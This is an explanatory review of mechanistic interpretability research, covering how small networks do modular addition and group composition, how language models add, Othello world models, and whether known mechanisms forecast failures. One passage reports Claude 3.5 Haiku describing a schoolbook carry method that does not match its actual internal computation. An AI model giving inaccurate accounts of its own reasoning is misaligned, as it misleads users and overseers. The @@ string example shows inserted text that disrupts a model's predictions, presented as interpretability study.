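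One can also accept several explanations. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. This is reasonable if the explanations agree about every intervention and input that matters to the user. If they disagree about one, the user can test it. But accepting several explanations is a serious concession for someone who thinks that understanding consists in having the right internal structure. If two incompatible algorithms fit a network equally well and only one of them would count as understanding, the structure doesn't determine whether the network understands.

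Anyone who makes such a claim should therefore say which translations they allowed. For the adding network, "GPT-2 small works out *x* + *y* first" is too vague to check. A precise version would specify the trained network, the range of numbers, the layer and activations that carry *x* + *y*, and that the translation was a rotation. It would include the share of swaps that agreed on input pairs not used in the search, and the same score for an untrained copy. It would also specify which inputs it does not cover, since *x* + *y* accounts for only some inputs in that network's middle layers.

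## What do the mechanisms found so far look like?

Researchers have described very few trained networks in anything like that detail. The best-known case is a small transformer that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. There are only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and the network saw 30% of them in training.

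### Addition on a circle

The network represents numbers as angles. For an input *a*, the first layer supplies cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and *k*, the frequency, is how many full turns the point makes as *a* goes from 0 to 113. Later layers combine the coordinates of the two inputs, using two rules from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
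sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The final layer gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This last step is only a weighted sum, because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed for each answer *c* and the weights can store them. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. So the score peaks when *c* equals *a* + *b* or differs from it by 113, and the network needs no separate step to wrap the sum around at 113.

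A single frequency leaves near ties. With *k* = 14, the right answer to 55 + 71 scores 1, but 5 and 21 both score 0.998. The network therefore adds up scores at five frequencies. If all five count equally, the totals for a few answers are:

| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
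| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer gets a higher total than 29 does, so the right answer wins easily.

The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those scores with the formula's, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. If the formula had missed something the network relied on, the loss should have risen. Removing any of the five frequencies seriously harmed the network's performance, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The description has gaps, since 79 of the 512 units in the middle layer did not closely fit a single frequency, but it covers every step from input to output, which few descriptions of trained networks do.

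### From memorising to generalising

The network soon got all its training sums right but still failed on most others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Because they knew which frequencies the finished network used, Nanda and colleagues could go back through saved copies of the network and separate the two ways of getting answers. They measured restricted loss by keeping only the five frequencies, which shows how well the circle method works by itself. They measured excluded loss by removing those frequencies and testing the network on its training sums, which shows how well memorisation works by itself. The two measures divide training into three phases:

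| Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | The network memorises the training sums |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | The circle method forms and takes over |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | The memorised answers disappear, and accuracy on new sums jumps |

For 8,000 passes, the network was changing from one method to another while its losses on both familiar and unfamiliar sums stayed flat. A tester who saw only the answers would not have noticed. The jump came from weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Once the circle method worked, the memorised answers only added to the penalty, so training removed them. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never made the jump. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats grokking as a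 competition between a memorising and a generalising mechanism, and hypothesises that no other kind of mechanism matters for the loss in modular addition.

Nanda and colleagues could compute these measures only after reverse-engineering the trained network. They say they could not predict when the jump would come.

### Different methods for the same sums

A slightly different network may add in a different way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59. One used the method above, which they call the Clock. In the other, they had fixed the attention so that it weighted both inputs equally, and this network used a method they call the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint lies in. The score gains an extra factor:

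|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the method unreliable for inputs on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have the centre as their midpoint, and so do 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. When the researchers left the Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as the formula predicts. It got 32.8% of all sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's scores on a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

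Both networks gave the right answers before anyone interfered with them, so testing their sums would not have told them apart. Even the analysis of the Pizza network was incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked what the network's middle layer computes by running every possible input through it, but did not work out how the layer computes it.

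McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more general algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in every group. If this is correct, the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, as it did in the networks they trained. But the Pizza formula predicts which sums will fail when a network has only one circle left and the general algorithm doesn't, so whether two networks "add in the same way" depends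 on what someone wants to predict about them.

A mechanism can also look messier than it is. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, and some researchers took this as a sign of a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to the mathematical tool used to analyse the networks, which suits addition but not multiplication. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1 modulo 7. Ordering the numbers by exponent shows that the network uses only a few frequencies and is again adding on a circle.

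### Rival accounts of networks that combine shuffles

In the examples so far, later researchers mostly added to earlier descriptions. But two teams reached conflicting conclusions about a slightly harder task, combining two shuffles of five cards into one. There are 120 possible shuffles, and doing one after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and addition modulo 113 is another example.

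Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, which is a square grid of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. It then scores each possible answer:

score of c = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

Here ρ(*a*) is the matrix for shuffle *a*, *c*⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *c*, and "tr" (the trace) is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If *c* is the right answer, undoing it puts every card back where it started, which gives the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the circle method is a special case. Two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers removed the product of the main matrices from the middle layer, the loss rose from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.

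Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this set-up exactly but found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. On their account, each unit checks whether a particular card ends up in a particular place. Take a unit that checks whether the first card ends up last. The first shuffle moves that card to some position, and the second shuffle moves the card in some position to the end. The first card ends up last only if these two positions are the same. The network gives the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle and the opposite values for the other, so the two values add to zero exactly when the positions match. A nonzero sum can activate the unit, which is evidence that the first card is not last. Together, the checks for all 25 combinations of card and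 place identify the resulting shuffle.

The two accounts are hard to distinguish using the network's scores. For the main matrices, the trace is one less than the number of cards that the true and proposed answers put in the same place. A network that multiplied these matrices would therefore favour the same answers, to the same degree, as one that counted matching cards.

Stander and colleagues tried to distinguish them with interventions on 128 trained networks. The networks' units lose information by turning negative totals into zero, so the researchers predicted that the networks would work at least as well if negative totals became positive instead. After the change, the networks remained perfectly accurate and their loss fell, a result the matrix account gives no reason to expect. Accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers reversed the sign of one shuffle's values, which stops matching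 positions from cancelling, but stayed at 100% when they reversed both signs.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tested the accounts more strictly. They trained 100 networks on the same task and tried to turn each explanation into a compact proof of the networks' accuracy. For every network, the card-position account guaranteed only that accuracy was at least 0%, which is trivially true. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account because it doesn't specify how the middle layer multiplies. They also repeated the earlier interventions on a network that the card-position account could not fit and got similar results, which showed that the interventions were weaker evidence than they had seemed.

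Wu and colleagues propose that both teams saw part of one mechanism. The main matrices act on five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and shuffling the cards rearranges these points. A unit built from such points fits the matrices and also gives the same value to every shuffle that puts a certain card in a certain place. This also explained a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. Networks need as few as 25 units for the common set and at least 100 for the rare one.

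Using the new explanation, Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. They could not guarantee any accuracy for roughly half of the networks, and when they inspected these, they found that many differed from the explanation. They accept that they understand only about half of the networks. They also warn that a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

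In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that, for any finite group, each unit almost certainly learns to use one basic set of matrices under idealised training. This explains why Chughtai and colleagues saw units specialise. However, the theorem assumes that units square their inputs and that the network trains on every possible pair, so it doesn't settle how the disputed networks work.

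Several teams needed more than a year to get this far with a network that has one middle layer and 14,400 possible inputs. Anyone who describes a mechanism in a large language model has far less to check that description against.

### How large models add

Three groups have studied how language models do ordinary addition, and at first sight they disagree.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues looked at individual units in several open models and found many that follow a simple rule. For example, a unit may become active when the answer to an arithmetic problem lies within a certain range, or leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each unit makes a group of answers more likely, and the right answer gets the most support overall. They call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with memorisation and with a general algorithm.

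Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for patterns across many units in similar models. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They argue that the models add by rotating these circles, much like the Clock method, but they could not determine how the units perform the rotation.

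Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced individual calculations through the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Beckmann and Queloz, when the model adds 36 and 59, features on one path estimate the sum at roughly 92 while features on another work out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95.

These descriptions are more compatible than they sound. If a model places numbers on a circle of ten, a researcher looking at one unit would expect it to respond to a remainder after division by 10. The word "heuristics" may also understate what the parts do together. Neither path can add by itself, but if the rough path is never off by more than 4 and the last digit is always right, the two together always give the right answer, because no two numbers between 88 and 96 have the same last digit. The accounts would differ more on large numbers, where a procedure that works digit by digit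 could continue after a fixed collection of ranges had run out.

When asked how it got 95 for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method people learn at school and write about. This is a good explanation of why 36 + 59 is 95, so it counts towards Hills's criterion of being able to explain a fact. But it doesn't match the method Lindsey and colleagues found the model using, so a tester can't find out how a model reached an answer just by asking it.

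### Do networks build models of a world?

A world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some domain and helps produce the system's behaviour. The strongest evidence for one comes from the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a 64-square grid and turn over any opposing discs they trap. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

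In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to produce legal moves almost without error, even in games with an opening they had excluded from its training. They then trained probes, which are small networks that predict a fact from a model's activations. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

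A flexible probe might compute the board position itself from a complicated record of the moves. Simple linear probes, which can compute much less, failed at first but succeeded when Neel Nanda and others looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When the researchers in both studies changed the model's record of a square, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one, so the model contains a record of the board and uses it.

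Beckmann and Queloz add that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so the activations partly reproduce the grid's shape. They admit that this is weaker evidence, since nobody has shown that the model uses the arrangement, and a fainter version of it appeared when Li and colleagues applied the method to random data. Later work found that the model relies less on its record of the board as a game nears its end, and that it uses many local rules, such as one that applies only when a certain square has just been played.

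By contrast, the network that Vafa and colleagues trained on Manhattan taxi routes learned an inaccurate map that included invented roads. When the researchers forced it to take a detour at 1% of turns, the share of journeys it completed fell from nearly all to about two thirds. With an accurate map, it would have found another way. A network trained on random journeys instead of efficient ones coped much better, so the failure seems to have come from the training routes and not from a general inability of transformers to learn a map.

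In 2025 Vafa and colleagues tested what such models rely on when they learn something new, a tendency researchers call an inductive bias. They trained a transformer on millions of simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model had been using Newton's law of gravitation, because the force follows from the masses and the distance. But its predictions were poor, and the formulas that best fitted them made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

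This result is good evidence that the model had not learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse, but weaker evidence that it had learned no structure at all, because someone can predict orbits from Kepler's laws without knowing anything about forces.

The same team tested Othello models too. After further training to draw the board, the models often got squares wrong, but the boards they drew tended to allow the same next moves as the real one. This is consistent with the probes, which show that information about each square is present and affects the next move. The new tests suggest that a model learning another task relies most on whatever helped with the old one, which for Othello is the list of legal moves. Someone who says that a model "has a world model" should therefore say whether they mean that it uses the representation for its original task, which tests have shown for the Othello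 model, or that it can put the representation to new uses, which they have not.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models can understand. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping how things are connected, and they distinguish three tiers according to what a model connects:

| Tier | What the model must have | Their main evidence |
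|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature that links many different descriptions of one thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| State-of-the-world | Links between features that match facts, kept up to date if the facts change | Recall of facts, and the Othello model |
| Principled | A compact mechanism that replaces a collection of memorised cases | The network that adds modulo 113 |

Anthropic's researchers checked that only the Golden Gate Bridge fully activates its feature, while similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks activate it weakly at most, so it is unlikely to represent bridges or landmarks in general. They found the feature with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Beckmann and Queloz note that this method can produce features that are only statistical artefacts. This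 feature is probably not one of them, because an artefact would be unlikely to have an effect as specific as the one in the experiment where Claude claimed to be the bridge.

But in that experiment the researchers forced the feature far above its normal range, so the result is weaker evidence of what the feature does in an ordinary conversation. A more useful test of conceptual understanding would be to turn the feature off. Researchers could then check whether the model can still answer questions about the bridge's city, colour and length, and whether it answers questions about other bridges as well as before.

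For the middle tier, Beckmann and Queloz explain how the weights in a layer could connect a feature for the bridge with a feature for being in San Francisco. Their example is idealised, but researchers have confirmed by intervention that these layers are mainly responsible for recalling facts. For single facts, it seems fair to object that a stored link between two features is just an entry in a lookup table. The Othello model is a stronger case because it has to work out a new board state after every move and couldn't retrieve the answer from a stored fact.

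The modular addition network is their best case for principled understanding, and they say it functionally satisfies the main conditions philosophers have proposed. It is a strong case for Wilkenfeld's idea that understanding is compression, because analysis of its mechanism shows that five frequencies and a few lines of trigonometry can generate all 12,769 answers. Only that analysis reveals the compression, since the network is large enough to memorise every answer. A table of the answers would take about 89,000 bits, and the network has roughly 226,000 weights, each of which takes several bits.

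The network does less well on other criteria. It only outputs a number, so it can't follow or give explanations, which Hills requires. It can answer Woodward's "what if" questions about any other pair of inputs, but not about a different modulus, such as 112, because 113 is built into its weights. A student who had learned the principle of modular addition could switch at once. The evidence supports the claim that the network understands sums modulo 113, in the sense of having compressed them, but not that it understands modular addition in general.

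Beckmann and Queloz partly allow for this by distinguishing crystallised understanding, which training has fixed in the weights, from fluid understanding, which lets a system find a new principle while it is working. They acknowledge that the network is a toy, but argue that real language models contain such mechanisms too, citing circuits for comparing numbers, working out who received an object, and deciding where to break a line of text.

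### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz complicate their argument by noting that a large model rarely has just one mechanism for a task. It has a "motley mix" of many, which vary widely in quality and run in parallel. When Claude 3.5 completes a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, one path makes all sports more likely because the sentence mentions a sport, while another connects Jordan with basketball and suppresses the alternatives. Beckmann and Queloz compare the result to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ widely in expertise and mostly work alone.

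A general method can consist of several mechanisms running in parallel. The modular addition network is the clearest example of a general method in any trained network, and it works by adding up five scores. Each score rates two wrong answers almost as highly as the right one, but all five use the same regularity and make up for each other's weaknesses on every possible input. People also combine rough estimates with exact steps, for instance when they check a restaurant bill.

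The mix does more damage when good and bad mechanisms compete. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, whatever the argument is about. But other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are believable, and these can drown it out. A model is more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than an equally valid one whose premises say that all vegetations are institutions. Someone who had seen only the logical circuit might conclude that the model understands this kind of argument, and someone who had seen only the errors might conclude that it doesn't. (People also tend to judge arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, so the errors alone are poor evidence of a difference between models and people.)

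One experiment suggests that memorisation can sometimes be separated from reasoning in a model. Merullo and colleagues measured how much small changes to different weights affect a model's average error across many inputs. Weights that matter for only a few inputs hardly affect this average. When they removed the components that mattered least on average, the model became much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given. This would be hard to explain if all the model's abilities came from the same store of memorised text.

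Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model can have real understanding and still not deserve the trust people usually give to someone who understands, because nobody can tell from a good answer which mechanisms produced it. This seems right, but it also limits their own argument. Finding a mechanism shows that a model has a certain ability, but a claim that the model understands arithmetic or logic is usually about most of its answers. To support that claim, researchers would also need to measure how often the mechanism decides the answer, for example by switching it off across a large sample of ordinary questions and counting how many answers change.

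## Can a known mechanism tell us in advance where a model will fail?

Researchers can use a description of a mechanism to make predictions. The formula for the Pizza network, one of the small networks that add numbers on a circle, correctly predicted which sums the network would get wrong, but only after researchers had removed all but one of its circles. People who rely on a model need predictions about the intact model and about inputs that nobody has tried. A hospital, for example, would want to know in advance which patient notes a model will misread.

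### What a forecast has to beat

A useful forecast specifies before the test which inputs the model will get right and which it will get wrong. Such a forecast could come from the account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, in which the model combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit. If the estimate for 36 + 59 came out at 101, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 105, so the model would be wrong by ten. The account therefore predicts that bad estimates will produce errors of ten, not three or seven. A tester could check this on a few thousand sums.

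A forecast based on a mechanism also has to beat forecasts made without looking inside the model. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, someone who always predicts a correct answer will be right 95% of the time, so a researcher who studies the mechanism and is also right 95% of the time has not improved on that accuracy. Someone could make better forecasts by studying the model's past answers and noticing, for example, that it makes more errors on long questions. We should credit knowledge of the mechanism only with the improvement it adds to such methods.

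*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) proposes that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is reproducible if repeated analyses find the same mechanism, even on somewhat different inputs, and predictive if it implies something about cases nobody has examined.

In their example, a network translates English into Spanish, which has to give "doctor" a gender even when the English sentence doesn't. In its training text, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit in the network that makes translations masculine might therefore detect either doctors or men. Both explanations fit every sentence like those in the training text, so analyzing more of them won't show which is right. A sentence that describes a female doctor could, because the two explanations lead to different predictions. If the unit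 detects doctors, it will become active and push the translation towards the masculine, which would be a bias worth fixing.

Lee and colleagues rate four common families of methods against the three standards and conclude that none meets them all. They think sparse autoencoders, the method that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, fail on reproducibility. They cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers found by studying chats, which did not carry over to ordinary web text. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but several groups have tested how well knowledge of a model's internals predicts its behaviour.

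### An illusion built from a mechanism

Many emails, court rulings and computer files have a maximum line length. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku still decides where to end a line.

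In their main example the limit is 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word is "aluminum". With a space before it, the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 characters and fits. The model handles such cases in four steps:

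1. It estimates how many characters the current line contains by adding up the lengths of the tokens.
2. It estimates the limit from the lengths of earlier lines.
3. It compares these estimates to find how many characters are left.
4. It compares the space left with the length of the likely next word, and predicts a line break if the word is too long.

The counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve in a six-dimensional part of the activations. Attention heads, which are parallel units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with the curve for the limit. When the researchers substituted a different count, the model's prediction of where to break the line changed. When they deleted this part of the activations, the model's predictions got much worse only where a line break came next.

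The forecast came from studying the counting heads in other kinds of text. At the end of a line, some of these heads normally draw information from the previous line break. In listings of changes to computer code, the same heads drew on the symbol @@, which separates parts of the listing. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that @@ might therefore disrupt the counting in ordinary prose, where it has no special meaning, so they inserted it into the passage about aluminium without changing the length of the line. The heads drew on it as predicted, and this disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79.

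To test whether any stray characters would have the same effect, the researchers inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely next token. A few strings substantially disrupted the prediction, and most of these, including >>, }} and @@, looked like code or separators. Strings that diverted the counting heads more also tended to change the prediction more. Inserting @@ also misled the model when the researchers asked it which of two lines was shorter, because it answered according to the length of the text after the @@.

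Someone who had only watched Claude 3.5 Haiku wrap ordinary prose would have had no reason to suspect @@, so knowing the mechanism gave a better forecast than those observations would have. But a tester who knew nothing about the heads could have found the same disruptive strings by trying all 180. Knowing the mechanism shortened the search and explained the result, but it didn't reveal a weakness that behavioural tests would have missed. The main results also come from a single passage, and they show how to cause errors but not how often they occur in normal use.

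For some texts, the account does not yield a prediction, because Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model determines the line-length limit when earlier lines differ. It might use the longest line so far, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. Suppose a document has ten lines of up to 80 characters and then ten of up to 40. A model that used the longest line would keep using a limit of 80 and miss the new line breaks, while one that averaged recent lines would adapt after a few lines. This test would be easy to run and would help show how the model determines the limit.

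We also can't assume that a model counts everything this way. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for the same kind of curve in three open models and four other tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or how far a line is indented. They found it only for quantities that the model can work out locally from the tokens. When the model had to combine information from different places or work out a meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no clear shape.

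### Checking the mechanism on each new question

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's individual answers would be right. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, on five tasks. For each task, they started with an algorithm that causal abstraction had at least partly matched to the model on familiar questions. They then changed the questions in ways that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign or adding typos, and the model made more mistakes.

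One task uses sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango, where the model has to name the person who receives an object. The algorithm first works out whether the answer is the first or the second name. The method that worked best, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model is still taking this step:

1. Run the model on a new sentence and note its answer. Suppose it gives the first name.
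2. Copy the activations that should carry the value "first".
3. Insert them into a run on an old sentence that the model handles correctly, such as one about Anna and Ben.
4. Check whether the model now answers "Anna", the first name in the old sentence.
5. Repeat this with other old sentences.

In its simplest form, the new sentence's score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of these swaps that give the expected answer.

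A high score suggests that the model reached its new answer by its usual method, so the answer is probably right. A low score suggests that the method failed. The researcher can make this prediction without knowing the right answer to the new question.

Value probing takes less computation because it needs no swaps. The researchers train a simple classifier to read "first" or "second" from the same activations, using only old sentences. They then check how confident the classifier is on a new sentence. If the activations fall close to the boundary between the two values, or far from anything in the old sentences, the classifier should be unsure, and the researchers predict that the model will be wrong.

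Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the tokens in its answer. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The table covers seven of the ten changes they tried. The confidence column gives the best result from four confidence measures.

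| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received an object: names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| Whether a price is in a range: new currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| Recalling facts: another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.691 |
| Recalling facts: different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
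| Multiple-choice exam: distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| Following an instruction: longer text | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.860 | 0.846 |
| Following an instruction: reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing did worse than plain confidence on five of the seven changes in the table. On familiar questions, counterfactual simulation had a much smaller advantage, and on the multiple-choice exam it had none (0.785 against 0.810 for confidence). The exam mixes subjects as different as international law and abstract algebra, so a single algorithm describes very little of what the model does on it. Counterfactual simulation forecast best where researchers understood the mechanism best, as we should expect if its accuracy depends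 on knowing the mechanism.

Even a real mechanism can be useless for predicting failures. Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not its final answer is right. To forecast a failure, a researcher has to find a step that the model sometimes gets wrong.

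The scores also look better than they would in practice, because half of the answers in each test set were wrong. Suppose a check flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the model is wrong only 4% of the time, as it was on the longer instructions. Out of 1,000 answers, the check would flag 36 of the 40 wrong ones and 96 of the 960 right ones, so almost three-quarters of the warnings would be false alarms. That rate might be acceptable for a medical question but not for routine email.

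Counterfactual simulation needs the new question and a run of the model, so it can warn a user before they act on an answer, but it can't list in advance the kinds of question the model will fail on.

### Predicting which rule a network has learned

To produce such a list, a researcher would have to study the model on familiar inputs and forecast its behaviour on different ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did this with 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets as acceptable or not. They chose the training strings so that two rules would always agree. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, at every point in the string, the closing brackets so far don't outnumber the opening ones. If *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) are the numbers of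 opening and closing brackets up to position *j*, and the string has length *n*, the rules are:

counting: o(n) = c(n)
nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | Accept | Accept | Training and test |
|)) | Reject | Reject | Training and test |
|)( | Accept | Reject | Test only |

All 270 networks got at least 99% of the familiar strings right, so a test with only those strings would have made them look nearly the same. On the unfamiliar strings, 66 networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 classified the unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone. They can't have relied on that for the familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for many of them.

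Li and colleagues found that in some networks, an attention head at the end of the string gave consistently more weight, or consistently less, to the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. A network doesn't need this information to follow the counting rule, so they predicted that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. However, only 68% of the networks that rejected most of these strings had such a head.

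This forecast easily beats one that uses answers to familiar strings, since those answers contain almost no information about the rule. But there is another rival that needs no access to activations. Someone who knows how the engineers set up a network could use its number of layers and the strength of its weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Li and colleagues compared the approaches on networks they had held back, again with a score for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

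| What the forecaster uses | New networks with familiar settings | New networks with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has one of the special heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Only the training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings alone were the best guide when the forecaster had seen other networks with the same settings. In the harder case, where the settings were new, they were nearly useless, but looking inside the network at its activations still helped.

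A standard learning program used the general statistics to make forecasts that were slightly better than those from the special heads. These statistics, such as the largest attention weight and how much attention goes to the end of the string, make no use of the idea of nesting. This makes it harder to credit the interpretation, because activations can support good forecasts even if nobody understands what they mean.

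### Do forecasts need causes?

To test whether the special heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues replaced every head's attention with equal attention to all earlier tokens. A network that relied on its special heads to apply the rule should then have accepted more of the badly nested strings. Networks with one type of special head did, but networks with the other type followed the rule more closely after the change. Heads of this second type therefore worked against the rule, even though their presence was a sign that a network followed it.

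That result depends on how the heads are sorted. The researchers found the opposing heads by sorting heads according to what they did on the unfamiliar strings, and a quarter of the heads of this type on familiar strings behaved like the other type on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, the only behaviour the forecast used, removing either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. They also studied 79 larger networks that turned English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network can wrongly move the first auxiliary verb to the front ("Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?") or correctly move the main one ("Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"). Heads that focused on the main auxiliary helped to predict which networks would get this right, with a score of 0.76, but removing those heads changed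 almost nothing. Li and colleagues therefore present the opposing heads as proof that such cases exist, and don't suggest that they are typical.

These heads may predict a rule without causing it, as a barometer predicts a storm. This is consistent with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that a mechanistic explanation follow a chain of causes, because a pattern that merely accompanies the nesting rule does not explain how a network applies it. Someone who thinks that internal structure constitutes understanding would not count such a pattern as part of that structure. The pattern can still indicate which rule the network has learned, which may be all a user needs to decide whether to trust the network.

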